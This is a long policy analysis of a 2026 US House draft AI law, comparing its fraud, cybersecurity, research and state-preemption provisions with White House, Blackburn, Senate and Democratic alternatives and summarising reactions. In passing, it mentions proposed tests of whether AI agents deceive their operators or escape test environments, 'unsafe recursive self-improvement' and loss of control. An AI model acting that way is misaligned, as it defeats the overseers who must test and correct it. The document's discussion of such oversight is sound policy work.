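The draft's education provisions work mainly through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The NSF could pay for scholarships and for research on teaching AI in schools. It would have to designate up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools, and fund AI programs at universities outside the top 100 recipients of federal research money. The draft specifies no funding amounts for these programs. The summary describes a section 234 on teacher training that is not in the draft.

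### Fraud, impersonation and speech

Sections 131 and 132 would raise the maximum fines, but not the maximum prison sentences, for several existing federal crimes when the offender uses AI.

| Crime | Maximum now | Maximum with AI under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail or wire fraud | Normally a $250,000 fine for an individual; 20 years | $1 million; 20 years |
| Bank fraud | $1 million; 30 years | $2 million; 30 years |
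| Money laundering | $500,000 or twice the sum involved, whichever is greater; 20 years | $1 million or three times the sum, whichever is greater; 20 years |
| Impersonating a federal official | Normally a $250,000 fine; 3 years | $1 million; 3 years |

The draft doesn't define what it means to commit a crime "with the assistance of" AI, so a scammer who used AI to correct the spelling in an email might face the same higher fine as one who used it to clone the voice of a victim's daughter.

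The drafting may help some offenders who use AI. Mail and wire fraud that affects a bank or involves disaster relief already carries up to 30 years in prison. The draft would raise the maximum fine for these cases from $1 million to $2 million, whether or not the offender used AI. But it would also set a maximum fine of $1 million and a maximum prison term of 20 years for any mail or wire fraud committed with AI. A person who used AI to defraud a bank by email could argue that these lower limits applied. Congress could prevent this by adding the AI penalty to whatever maximum already applies.

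The impersonation provision adds a penalty to an existing offense. The offender would still have to pretend to be a federal official and then either act as one or demand or obtain something of value. The offense covers only federal officials, although the summary refers to "government officials". Prosecutors would need another law to charge someone who cloned a governor's voice.

Section 141 deals with jawboning, which the draft defines as official or unofficial efforts by federal employees to get a person or company to restrict, promote or alter lawful expression. The Commerce Department would study such pressure on AI platforms and, within a year of enactment, recommend legal remedies for people whose speech the government had suppressed. The definition of an AI platform includes automated systems that rank or recommend content, so the study would cover social media feeds as well as chatbots.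 Commerce would have to judge the conduct of its own administration, perhaps including its own officials, so the GAO, which works for Congress, would be more independent.

### Threat information and open-source software

Section 301 would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share technical information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. A bank that found malicious software on its network could send a rival the software's digital signature without risking an antitrust suit. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove certain personal information.

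The draft would change the law's end date from 2026 to 2035, although the summary gives the current end date as 2025. Because the draft had not passed by December 2026, the law needed a separate extension to stay in force beyond that year. The draft would also clarify that companies may use AI to detect and block attacks under the law, and would require the Department of Homeland Security to reach out to small and rural operators of critical infrastructure.

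Section 311 would require large frontier developers to give eligible maintainers of open-source code access to their frontier models for cybersecurity work, subject to "reasonable controls". Much commercial software relies on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and sometimes only one or two volunteers maintain it. AI models that are good at finding flaws in code could help these maintainers fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

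The maintainer would have to be based in the United States and show a need for help and the ability to use it. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to find that the software was critical and widely used. CISA would also decide which models had cybersecurity or software engineering abilities, a test that almost any current frontier model would pass. The duty is not limited to released models, so a developer might have to give a maintainer access to a model it had kept internal because of its hacking abilities. The developer could presumably insist on strict controls, such as letting the maintainer submit code for scanning without using the model directly.

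The section doesn't specify whether access must be free or how much use a developer must allow, and it sets no penalty for refusing. It authorizes CISA to award grants to maintainers but names no amount. The restriction to maintainers in the United States is hard to justify on security grounds, because a flaw in code maintained in Germany can expose an American hospital just as badly. The section would expire after three years.

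### Research computing and international standards

Apart from the testbeds, the main research provision would write the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. NAIRR, which the NSF already runs as a pilot program, gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models that universities often cannot afford. Under section 423, US-based researchers, teachers and students could use it, including those at companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. A "significant percentage" of its computing power would have to go to projects on AI safety and security or on other topics in the public interest.

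That could help produce the independent testing methods the draft's auditors would need. But section 423 authorizes no appropriation. It lets NAIRR accept donations from companies and charge some users, and the size of the required free tier depends partly on how much Congress provides. If most of the money came from large AI companies, academic research on their models would depend on their donations.

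Other sections would have the White House identify 20 data sets from federally funded research as priorities for training and testing AI, and set up prize competitions on subjects including interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and border security. The GAO would also review liquid cooling for data centers, which the draft covers in more than eight pages.

Section 411 directs the Energy Department and NIST to form coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards for AI. One such standard might be a common method for testing whether a model resists jailbreaks, so that a developer could test once and use the result in every country that accepted the method. The coalitions would promote standards developed in the United States, and their members would need adequate intellectual property protection and export controls.

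China could not join unless the US Trade Representative found that it had met its World Trade Organization commitments. Americans could still take part in international standards bodies that include China. This is sensible because leaving those bodies would give China more influence over their standards.

### Earlier bills and the breadth of the package

Several of these provisions follow or resemble earlier bills. The NAIRR section follows the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte introduced in 2025 with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The fraud penalties come from the AI Fraud Deterrence Act by Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. The cybersecurity extension resembles the WIMWIG Act by Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. The standards coalitions resemble part of the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024.

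The draft still shows signs of having been assembled from separate texts. Some of the workforce sections cite section 101 as the source of public comments, though section 241 would collect them, and the section on public data refers to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has been revoked. Obernolte and Trahan would have had to fix these references before introducing the text as a bill.

A package this broad can win votes because it gives many members something to support. Sponsors of the earlier bills get a chance to pass them, and members with a community college or small research university in their district can point to new programs there. Democrats who dislike preemption might accept it in return for layoff disclosures.

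The same breadth can lose the bill votes. An employer group that has no view on frontier AI may fight the layoff rule, while labor unions may find it too weak. A member who opposes new federal programs has dozens to object to. Several House committees, including Science, Homeland Security, Education and Workforce, and Judiciary, would also have to cooperate, and a chair who disliked one section could delay the rest.

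The popular provisions also have to wait for the disputed ones, even though Congress could extend a law on cyber threats or fund computers for universities without settling the argument over state AI laws. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI won unanimous committee approval three weeks after the draft appeared, which shows the advantage of moving provisions separately. But each popular provision that passes separately leaves the sponsors with less to offer members who are reluctant to vote for preemption.

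## Other federal proposals of 2026 to override state AI laws

When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn had already published plans for a national AI law. By September, a small group of senators was negotiating another. All these plans would override some state laws, but they differ on which ones and on what Congress would replace them with. None had become law by early December 2026. By then, EPIC had contested every federal move toward preemption for a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

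### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 20, 2026) contains seven groups of recommendations to Congress. It has no legal force and gives no orders to federal agencies, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. The administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

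The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It said states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also said states should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

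Only the limit on regulating development resembles the June draft. The other two would reach much further into how people use AI. For example, a landlord can legally rank rental applicants by hand. If a state required a written impact assessment only from landlords who ranked applicants with AI, those landlords could call the requirement an undue burden. The June draft would let the state keep such a rule. If a scammer cloned a voice to steal from a pensioner, the White House plan would let the state prosecute the scammer but not fine the company that made the voice model.

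Under the White House plan, states would keep their laws of general applicability, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI, including purchasing. The discussion draft has no exception for purchasing. A state that bought only models whose developers had published safety tests would therefore have a stronger legal position under the White House plan than under the draft, although courts often treat a state's purchases differently from its regulations.

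It is unclear whether the exception for general laws covers state child safety laws written specifically for chatbots. The exception includes "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers", which could include such laws. But the section on child safety refers only to "generally applicable" laws, and its example is a ban on child sexual abuse material that also applies when AI generates the images. If a company challenged a state chatbot law, it would cite the child safety section, and the state would cite the exception.

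In exchange, Congress would set rules for AI services that minors are likely to use. These services would have to check users' ages, for example by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House proposed no safety duties for frontier developers. It wanted national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models and to plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers.

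It also told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The June draft fits that advice poorly. The Commerce Department already exists, but the draft would give it power to write rules for frontier developers and would turn CAISI into a licensing authority. But the administration's view may have changed since March. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of July 17 that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models.

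### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, who had forced the 99–1 vote against the 2025 moratorium, released a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. The next day, Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported that she had criticized suggestions by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and others to limit state regulation without passing a federal law.

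Sen. Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would create far more federal law than the White House asked for. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that deployed someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

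Alston & Bird (2026) identified liability as one of the main differences between Blackburn's text and the White House's. The White House had advised Congress against "open-ended liability". On copyright, Blackburn would declare that training a model on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, while the White House wants the courts to decide. She would also end Section 230's protection for online platforms.

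Other provisions would require outside audits for political bias and make certain companies and federal agencies report AI-related job losses every quarter. The June draft would require employers to mention AI only in notices of mass layoffs. To address catastrophic risk, Blackburn would have the Energy Department run a program to evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Her office's summary lists no equivalent of the June draft's published safety frameworks.

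Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but her draft may not deliver one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) found that several provisions preempt certain state AI rules, but that the draft also explicitly lets states pass more protective laws. It also said that a general savings clause might leave substantial room for state consumer protection law. On this reading, much of the draft sets minimum standards that states can exceed. A chatbot company might then face both the new federal liability and fifty sets of state rules, which would make the draft hard to sell to businesses that want preemption because they want fewer rules.

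Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was still a discussion draft on April 22, when her office published endorsements of it in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Parts of it have advanced separately, including an amended version of her Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August.

### Cruz and the Senate negotiations

Cruz chairs that committee, so a Senate AI bill would normally need his cooperation. In September 2025 he published his own framework, which had "Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation" as one of its five pillars, according to R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. The only bill he introduced with it, the SANDBOX Act, dealt with a different pillar. It would let developers test and launch AI products that existing regulations might otherwise hold back (Senate Commerce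 Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*).

By the summer of 2026, Cruz was open to narrower preemption. On July 21 he said that if Blackburn introduced her children's privacy bill with narrowly focused language on AI preemption, he intended to bring it to a committee vote and expected to support it, according to NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association. On August 5 the committee approved four children's safety bills by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). They included Blackburn's bill and the CHATBOT Act, which Cruz sponsored with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

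The more ambitious plan emerged in September, when Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms that Senate aides and others had described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

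Both of these federal powers go beyond the June draft, which holds a company to its own framework and gives no one the power to stop a release just because a model is dangerous. A duty of care would let a court or regulator ask whether the company had done enough, whatever it had promised. But it is less predictable than a requirement to publish a report on time, because a developer may not learn what counts as enough care until someone sues.

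The duty the senators are discussing would also be narrower than Blackburn's, which covers any foreseeable harm to users. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A chatbot that pushed one teenager toward self-harm could violate Blackburn's duty but not one limited to catastrophes.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of a role for "independent judges". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They had published no text by September 14. On October 7, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) still described Thune's bill as under negotiation.

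### Democratic alternatives and the case for a federal floor

House Democrats took the opposite approach to preemption with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect state authority over AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A bill of this kind would preserve whatever rules states write, but it would not make anyone safer by itself, since it adds no federal duties.

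Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, focused instead on what a federal standard should contain. She was not part of Thune's negotiations. Her six-point framework of October 7 has no legislative text but is more demanding than the June draft on frontier safety. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, whereas the draft lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance with the standards.

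A committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts, for example, could test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. Developers would also have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The June draft does not list this as an incident, though a developer might have to report it as a loss of control. Cantwell left penalties for later discussion. Roll Call mentions states only as recipients of federal help with cyber defense.

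On the same day, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

In a letter to the Senate on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued for a federal floor. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. The signers included Consumer Reports; the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology; and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family. They objected to Congress eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards", but not to a national law as such.

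Some bills leave the question of state law open. Schatz introduced the AI Labeling Act on June 25 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would require companies to attach visible and machine-readable labels to AI-generated images, audio and video, whereas Trahan's office proposes voluntary standards in place of part of California's watermark law. Mintz's *AI* (2026) notes that the bill's effect on state disclosure laws is unclear. If Congress passed it without settling that, companies could still argue in court that it impliedly preempted conflicting state rules.

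### The proposals side by side

The table compares the June draft with the three other plans that would override state laws. The last column describes the Senate negotiations as of mid-September.

| | June 2026 draft | White House recommendations | Blackburn draft | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | All regulation of AI development; undue burdens on use; penalties on developers for other people's unlawful acts | Certain AI rules, under several separate provisions | State AI laws, with no published wording |
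| Duration | Three years | No end date | No end date in her office's summary | Not published |
| Exceptions | General laws, common-law claims, rules on deployed products | General laws, including some on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; a state's own use of AI | More protective state laws; a broad savings clause | Not published |
| Federal duties | Safety frameworks, model and incident reports, audits | Age checks and safety features for services minors are likely to use | Duty of care toward users; child safety rules; audits for political bias; job reports | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
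| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Existing agencies | Suits by federal and state attorneys general and private parties | Government power to block unsafe models, with court review |
| Role of the states | Attorneys general can opt in to enforce federal duties | Enforce their general laws | Attorneys general can sue; legislatures can add protections | Not published |

### Development only, or use as well

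The June draft blocks state laws on development and mostly leaves use to the states, while the White House would limit state power over both. A practical argument for treating development and use differently is that a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule on training affects customers everywhere. A company can adapt more easily to state rules on use, for example by showing a notice only to users in Colorado or turning on a filter in one state, without training a second model.

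This argument supports the draft's approach, but that approach would do little for the small companies that supporters of preemption often mention. Most start-ups build products on models that other companies trained. The state laws that affect them mainly regulate uses of AI, such as hiring tools, chatbots and medical software, and the draft would leave most of those laws in place. A start-up selling a hiring tool in twenty states could still face twenty sets of rules. Only a plan like the White House's would remove many of them.

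That relief would take more power from the states, which have long regulated consumer protection, insurance, housing and family law. Congress has no comparable AI rules ready to replace theirs. The White House's test would also be hard to apply, because "undue" has no fixed meaning. A state could not know whether its law was valid until a court had weighed the law's benefits against its burdens. Judges applying the draft's distinction between development and use would also face difficult cases, but they would only have to classify a law, not decide whether it was worth having.

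### Preemption with or without a federal standard

Congress could also block state laws before agreeing on federal ones. The 2025 moratorium would have done this, as would H.R. 5388, a House bill of September 2025 that pairs a temporary moratorium on certain state laws with a federal plan for AI leadership. AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

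Blocking state laws without setting a federal standard weakens the case for ever writing one. Companies that want relief from state rules have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange, but once they have the relief, they can oppose those duties without giving anything up. An end date on the block restores some of the pressure to accept them, but only as the date approaches. Supporters can argue that state laws cost companies money now, while a federal standard may take years to negotiate.

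Federal preemption also faces a political obstacle. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that overriding state AI laws will require a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Jung works at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, so opponents of preemption are not the only ones making this argument. Cruz's shift from a light-touch framework to negotiating a duty of care with a Democrat also supports it.

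A federal standard can replace the state laws Congress blocks only if it covers the same subject. The White House plan would block California's SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and offer rules on children's use of AI in return. Frontier developers would then have no binding safety duties on catastrophic risk, even with a national AI law in place. The federal rules in the June draft are closer in subject to the state laws it would block, but only for frontier models.

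A federal floor would avoid both problems, since it would override only state rules that were weaker than the federal one or conflicted with it. But companies would still have to follow the laws of many states, at a cost that depends on how those laws differ. If one state requires an audit every year and another every six months, a developer can satisfy both by doing one every six months. If one state requires a company to keep chatbot conversations as evidence and another requires it to delete them, the company can't use the same policy in both states. The three state laws on frontier AI mostly differ in the first way, so complying with all of them would be fairly cheap, but laws on how people use AI vary more.

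### One chatbot law under each proposal

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have kept passing AI laws despite Trump's threats. Idaho's chatbot law, for example, requires disclosures and procedures for addressing suicide.

Suppose another state copied Idaho's duties but not its protection for model developers, so the state could fine the model's developer when a company running a chatbot broke the rules. Suppose the state also required developers to test every chatbot model before release to see whether it encouraged self-harm.

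Under the June draft, the disclosures and suicide procedures would probably survive because they govern a product in use. The fine on the developer would probably survive as well, unless a court decided that the developer could avoid it only by changing how it trained the model. The testing rule would be blocked for three years. No federal test would replace it, because the draft does not count encouraging self-harm as a catastrophic risk.

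The White House plan would permanently block the testing rule, and probably the fine too, because the fine punishes a developer for what another company did. The disclosures and suicide procedures would survive only if a court considered them protection for children and consumers rather than an undue burden. If they were struck down, minors would still have the federal safety features, but an adult who told a chatbot he wanted to die would have no equivalent protection under the plan.

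Under Blackburn's draft, the state could probably keep any rule that protected users more than federal law did, though the draft's provisions on particular subjects might still preempt part of the state's law. If a user died, the family could also sue the developer under federal law for a defective design or a failure to warn, without waiting for the state to act.

The Senate bill's effect on the chatbot law would depend on wording that the negotiators had not published. The whole law would survive if the bill overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, but could fall if it overrode state AI laws generally. In that case, the federal duty of care would not help a suicidal user because it covers only catastrophes, and Congress would have to pass something like the CHATBOT Act at the same time to avoid leaving a gap.

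## Reactions to the draft in June and July 2026

Six House members, three from each party, backed the draft on June 4. Within hours, a group of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey rejected it. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) says that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and cannot be the basis for productive talks. Lieu's opposition was awkward for the sponsors because he had led the Task Force with Obernolte and the draft included his bill on AI fraud. He later called it "terrific" that members were engaged but still considered the framework insufficient, according to Legis1.

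The commission did not name a provision it disliked or a change that would win its support. Trahan told Hendrix that anyone who found the transparency and audit rules too weak should "just name me the additional policies", though she would refuse any that were vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Bullock, who also wanted changes, asked which bill was adequate if this one wasn't, since most other federal proposals relied on voluntary programs.

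Outside Congress, early supporters included two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also viewed the draft favorably. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) welcomed the transparency rules, licensed auditors and single federal standard, but wanted the sponsors to get the details right. Unions, consumer groups, AI safety groups and state legislators mostly opposed the draft, and nearly all of them objected to preemption.

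### States would lose power before federal protection begins

Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the draft would take power from the states while promising that Congress would "eventually" create safeguards. The group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* describes these safeguards as future frameworks that a divided Congress would probably never pass.

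That is half right, because the block would start on enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. But sections 111 and 112 already contain those duties, with deadlines and fines, so they would not depend on another vote. The group also listed consumer fraud among the subjects the draft leaves out, although the draft would raise the fines for several kinds of fraud committed with AI. The group's complaint is much stronger for discrimination, AI companions and harm to young people's mental health, for which the draft adds no federal protection.

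State legislators made a similar argument in a letter to Congress on June 16. The 203 signers came from 42 states and were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They wrote that the draft would override state laws on any AI model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", according to Route Fifty. This is correct except for frontier models, because the block on state laws covers models of all sizes but the federal duties apply only to frontier models.

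In her interview, Trahan described a narrower bargain in which the federal government's area was "frontier model development, not products, not deployment, not use." Her critics read the text more accurately than she did. Limiting section 121 to frontier models would have made it match her description.

The legislators expected to lose, among other laws, ones on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse material and ones protecting consumers' privacy. Section 121 would block a state law written specifically about training, but general laws on these subjects would survive. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, also warned Trahan about data privacy. She replied in the interview that the draft preserves state privacy laws and even relies on them, because the country has no comprehensive federal one. That is true of general privacy laws, but *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*,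 which defends the block as extremely narrow, concedes that it would probably reach a California privacy regulation on businesses that use personal information to train automated decision tools.

Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, said at a press conference that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable." The federal duties in the draft do not cover civil rights, though states could still enforce their general bans on discrimination.

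In a letter on June 18, more than 130 signatories made a broader attack on the distinction between development and use. They included the unions AFSCME and SEIU, Common Sense Media, the Writers Guild of America West and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the published letter, argues that companies can prevent dangerous behavior only through training. If a state forbade AI products from helping users build a biological weapon, companies could then say that the state was regulating training.

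"Only" is too strong, because a company can also filter a model's answers, and the draft expressly protects state laws on products. The letter is more convincing when it says that developers' own safety frameworks rely mainly on training, with filters as a last line of defense. A company could use that fact to argue that a filter would not be enough to comply.

The letter cites California's AB 1064, a bill to keep chatbots that posed certain risks away from children, as evidence that the industry already argues this way. Critics said the bill would force companies to change how they trained and evaluated their models. The letter's source for this is an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank and not an AI company, and the article objected that the bill was probably unconstitutional. Still, a company could make the same claim about training in a preemption case.

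Some of the letter's other examples are weaker. It warns that the draft could override laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if their systems fail. But those laws set conditions for operating a car, and the draft preserves rules on the use of products that contain AI models. The letter also lists state laws against unauthorized AI replicas of people, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Those laws should also remain in force to the extent that they deal with making or distributing a replica with a finished model.

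The signers answered this kind of reassurance by arguing that "preemption does not have to win in court to win." A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case to avoid years of litigation against a rich company. This objection doesn't depend on a broad reading of section 121, only on the section being unclear enough to argue about. Colorado's agreement to hold off enforcing its AI law against xAI during their lawsuit gives the objection some support.

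Trahan accepted that the line was hard to draw. She told Hendrix that if ambiguities in the text could override state consumer or civil rights law, "that's a problem I want to fix." But she denied that the task was impossible and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models. The comparison only partly supports her, because the EU act regulates both models and the systems built on them, so a company faces EU rules on either side of the line. Under the draft, a state law on the wrong side would be unenforceable, often with no federal rule to replace it.

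### The block would leave much of the patchwork in place

Most critics thought the draft's block on state AI laws was too wide, but it was narrower than what Republican leaders had already endorsed. On March 20, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairmen of the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science committees committed to act on the White House's AI framework, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). The framework would also limit how states regulate the use of AI, and it had no end date. Bullock observed that neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have the backing of their party's leadership.

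Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the White House was negotiating a separate package with Senator Marsha Blackburn. It would override some state AI laws in exchange for the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not a "blanket pre-emption" of laws on AI or child safety. Axios concluded that the House draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

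Critics who object that the block on state laws is too narrow have read the text correctly. Even the American Action Forum, which favors a federal standard for frontier development, says the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment and consumer applications.

The sponsors wrote in their Bloomberg op-ed of sparing innovators from "dozens of different legal regimes". The Demand Progress letter replied that this patchwork had not materialized, because the few states that had passed regulatory laws had deliberately made them consistent. This is a fair description of the three frontier laws, but state laws on how people use AI vary more. The draft would override the frontier laws, which conflict least, and leave most of the laws on AI use in place.

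Some Republicans opposed preemption itself. The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called it a "non-starter". Broader preemption might have pleased the White House, but it would not have won Roy's vote. The state legislators' letter had 98 Republican signatures, which suggests that many Republican state legislators agreed with him.

### Audits, trade secrets and incumbents

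Industry was divided over the federal duties. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk.

Few entrepreneurs would face an audit, because the requirement applies only to large frontier developers. Hedger's concern about confidentiality is more reasonable for those companies, even though they could impose security rules on their auditors. The section-by-section summary from Representative Jay Obernolte's office says state attorneys general could opt in to receive all the auditors' reports. If many did, dozens of offices might hold detailed accounts of a company's weaknesses, and a leak from any of them could help a competitor or a hacker.

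Trahan replied that "the two-person startup without a legal team is not in this regime," which is correct for nearly any company of that size. She said the sponsors had also intentionally excluded mid-size firms and open-weight developers. The text does not support that claim, because the reporting duties start at $50 million in revenue and cover models with published weights. She added that she and Obernolte were still evaluating the revenue threshold.

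Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, defended the verifiers against industry criticism and said doing without them would be riskier. His group nonetheless signed the Demand Progress letter because the group opposed the preemption that came with the audits.

Union leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, calling it a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies". But those companies would face audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day in place of three similar state laws. A smaller company that trains its own models could benefit more, since it might avoid California's rule on training data without taking on any federal duty.

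The union leaders also said the draft advanced the Trump administration's agenda. The administration did want preemption, but it was negotiating its own version with Blackburn. Axios described the White House as skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

### The duties are too weak for the danger

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) predicts a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" in which AI companies act with impunity. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gives up state laws "for nothing in return". Neither statement accounts for the draft's binding duties, penalties or role for state attorneys general in enforcement.

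The Demand Progress letter makes the argument more carefully. It calls the audit rules and state enforcement legitimate proposals that Congress should consider without preemption. But it says that even with them, the draft would not require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. This is close to accurate, since sections 111 and 112 would stop a dangerous release only if it broke a promise in the company's own framework.

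At least one frontier developer was publicly willing to accept stricter rules than the draft's. In a blog post about Trump's June executive order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing and letting governments block high-risk deployments, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The risks he listed included cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which the draft also covers. The sponsors could have gone further on these risks without losing the support of every company in the industry.

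J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper." The draft does authorize money for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

Bullock gave the best argument for passing modest duties anyway. He thinks AI could have severe consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will probably have to regulate it closely, because states lack the resources and the constitutional role to do so. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start before an emergency. On this view, even weak reporting and audit rules are valuable because they give officials practice and a legal basis for doing more. The argument depends on the Commerce Department taking the work seriously, which Bullock doubted. It also doesn't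 show that Congress must block state laws to create federal duties.

After the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, Trahan had another argument for Congress to act. She said the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest AI: "No law. No process. No oversight." Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed that Congress should act and also criticized ad hoc executive action as a substitute for clear standards. But he still disagreed with Trahan on state law. According to Roll Call, he had called preemption a "generational mistake" on the day the draft was released.

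The unions wanted stronger protection at work. Trahan told Hendrix that "labor is not a monolith" and that she was talking with all parts of it. She called the workforce title "a labor argument, not a chamber of commerce argument" and said the important question was whether workers had any power over how AI changes their jobs. The title would give workers information, such as an employer's statement about AI in a layoff notice, but no say in whether the employer adopts AI, so the unions had reason to consider it a poor trade.

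### Three years is too long, or too short

Critics of the three-year term mostly called it too long. In a June 17 letter, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible told Trahan that regulators were already falling behind and that a pause would be dangerous. The Demand Progress letter objected to restricting the states during what it called the most consequential years the technology will ever have.

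Its signers overstated their case when they claimed that the preemption language was no narrower than earlier attempts. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 was first proposed at ten years and covered more than model development. But a shorter preemption period can still do harm if AI changes quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by June the government had restricted it. A state that discovered a comparable danger early in 2027 could not write a rule on training until 2030.

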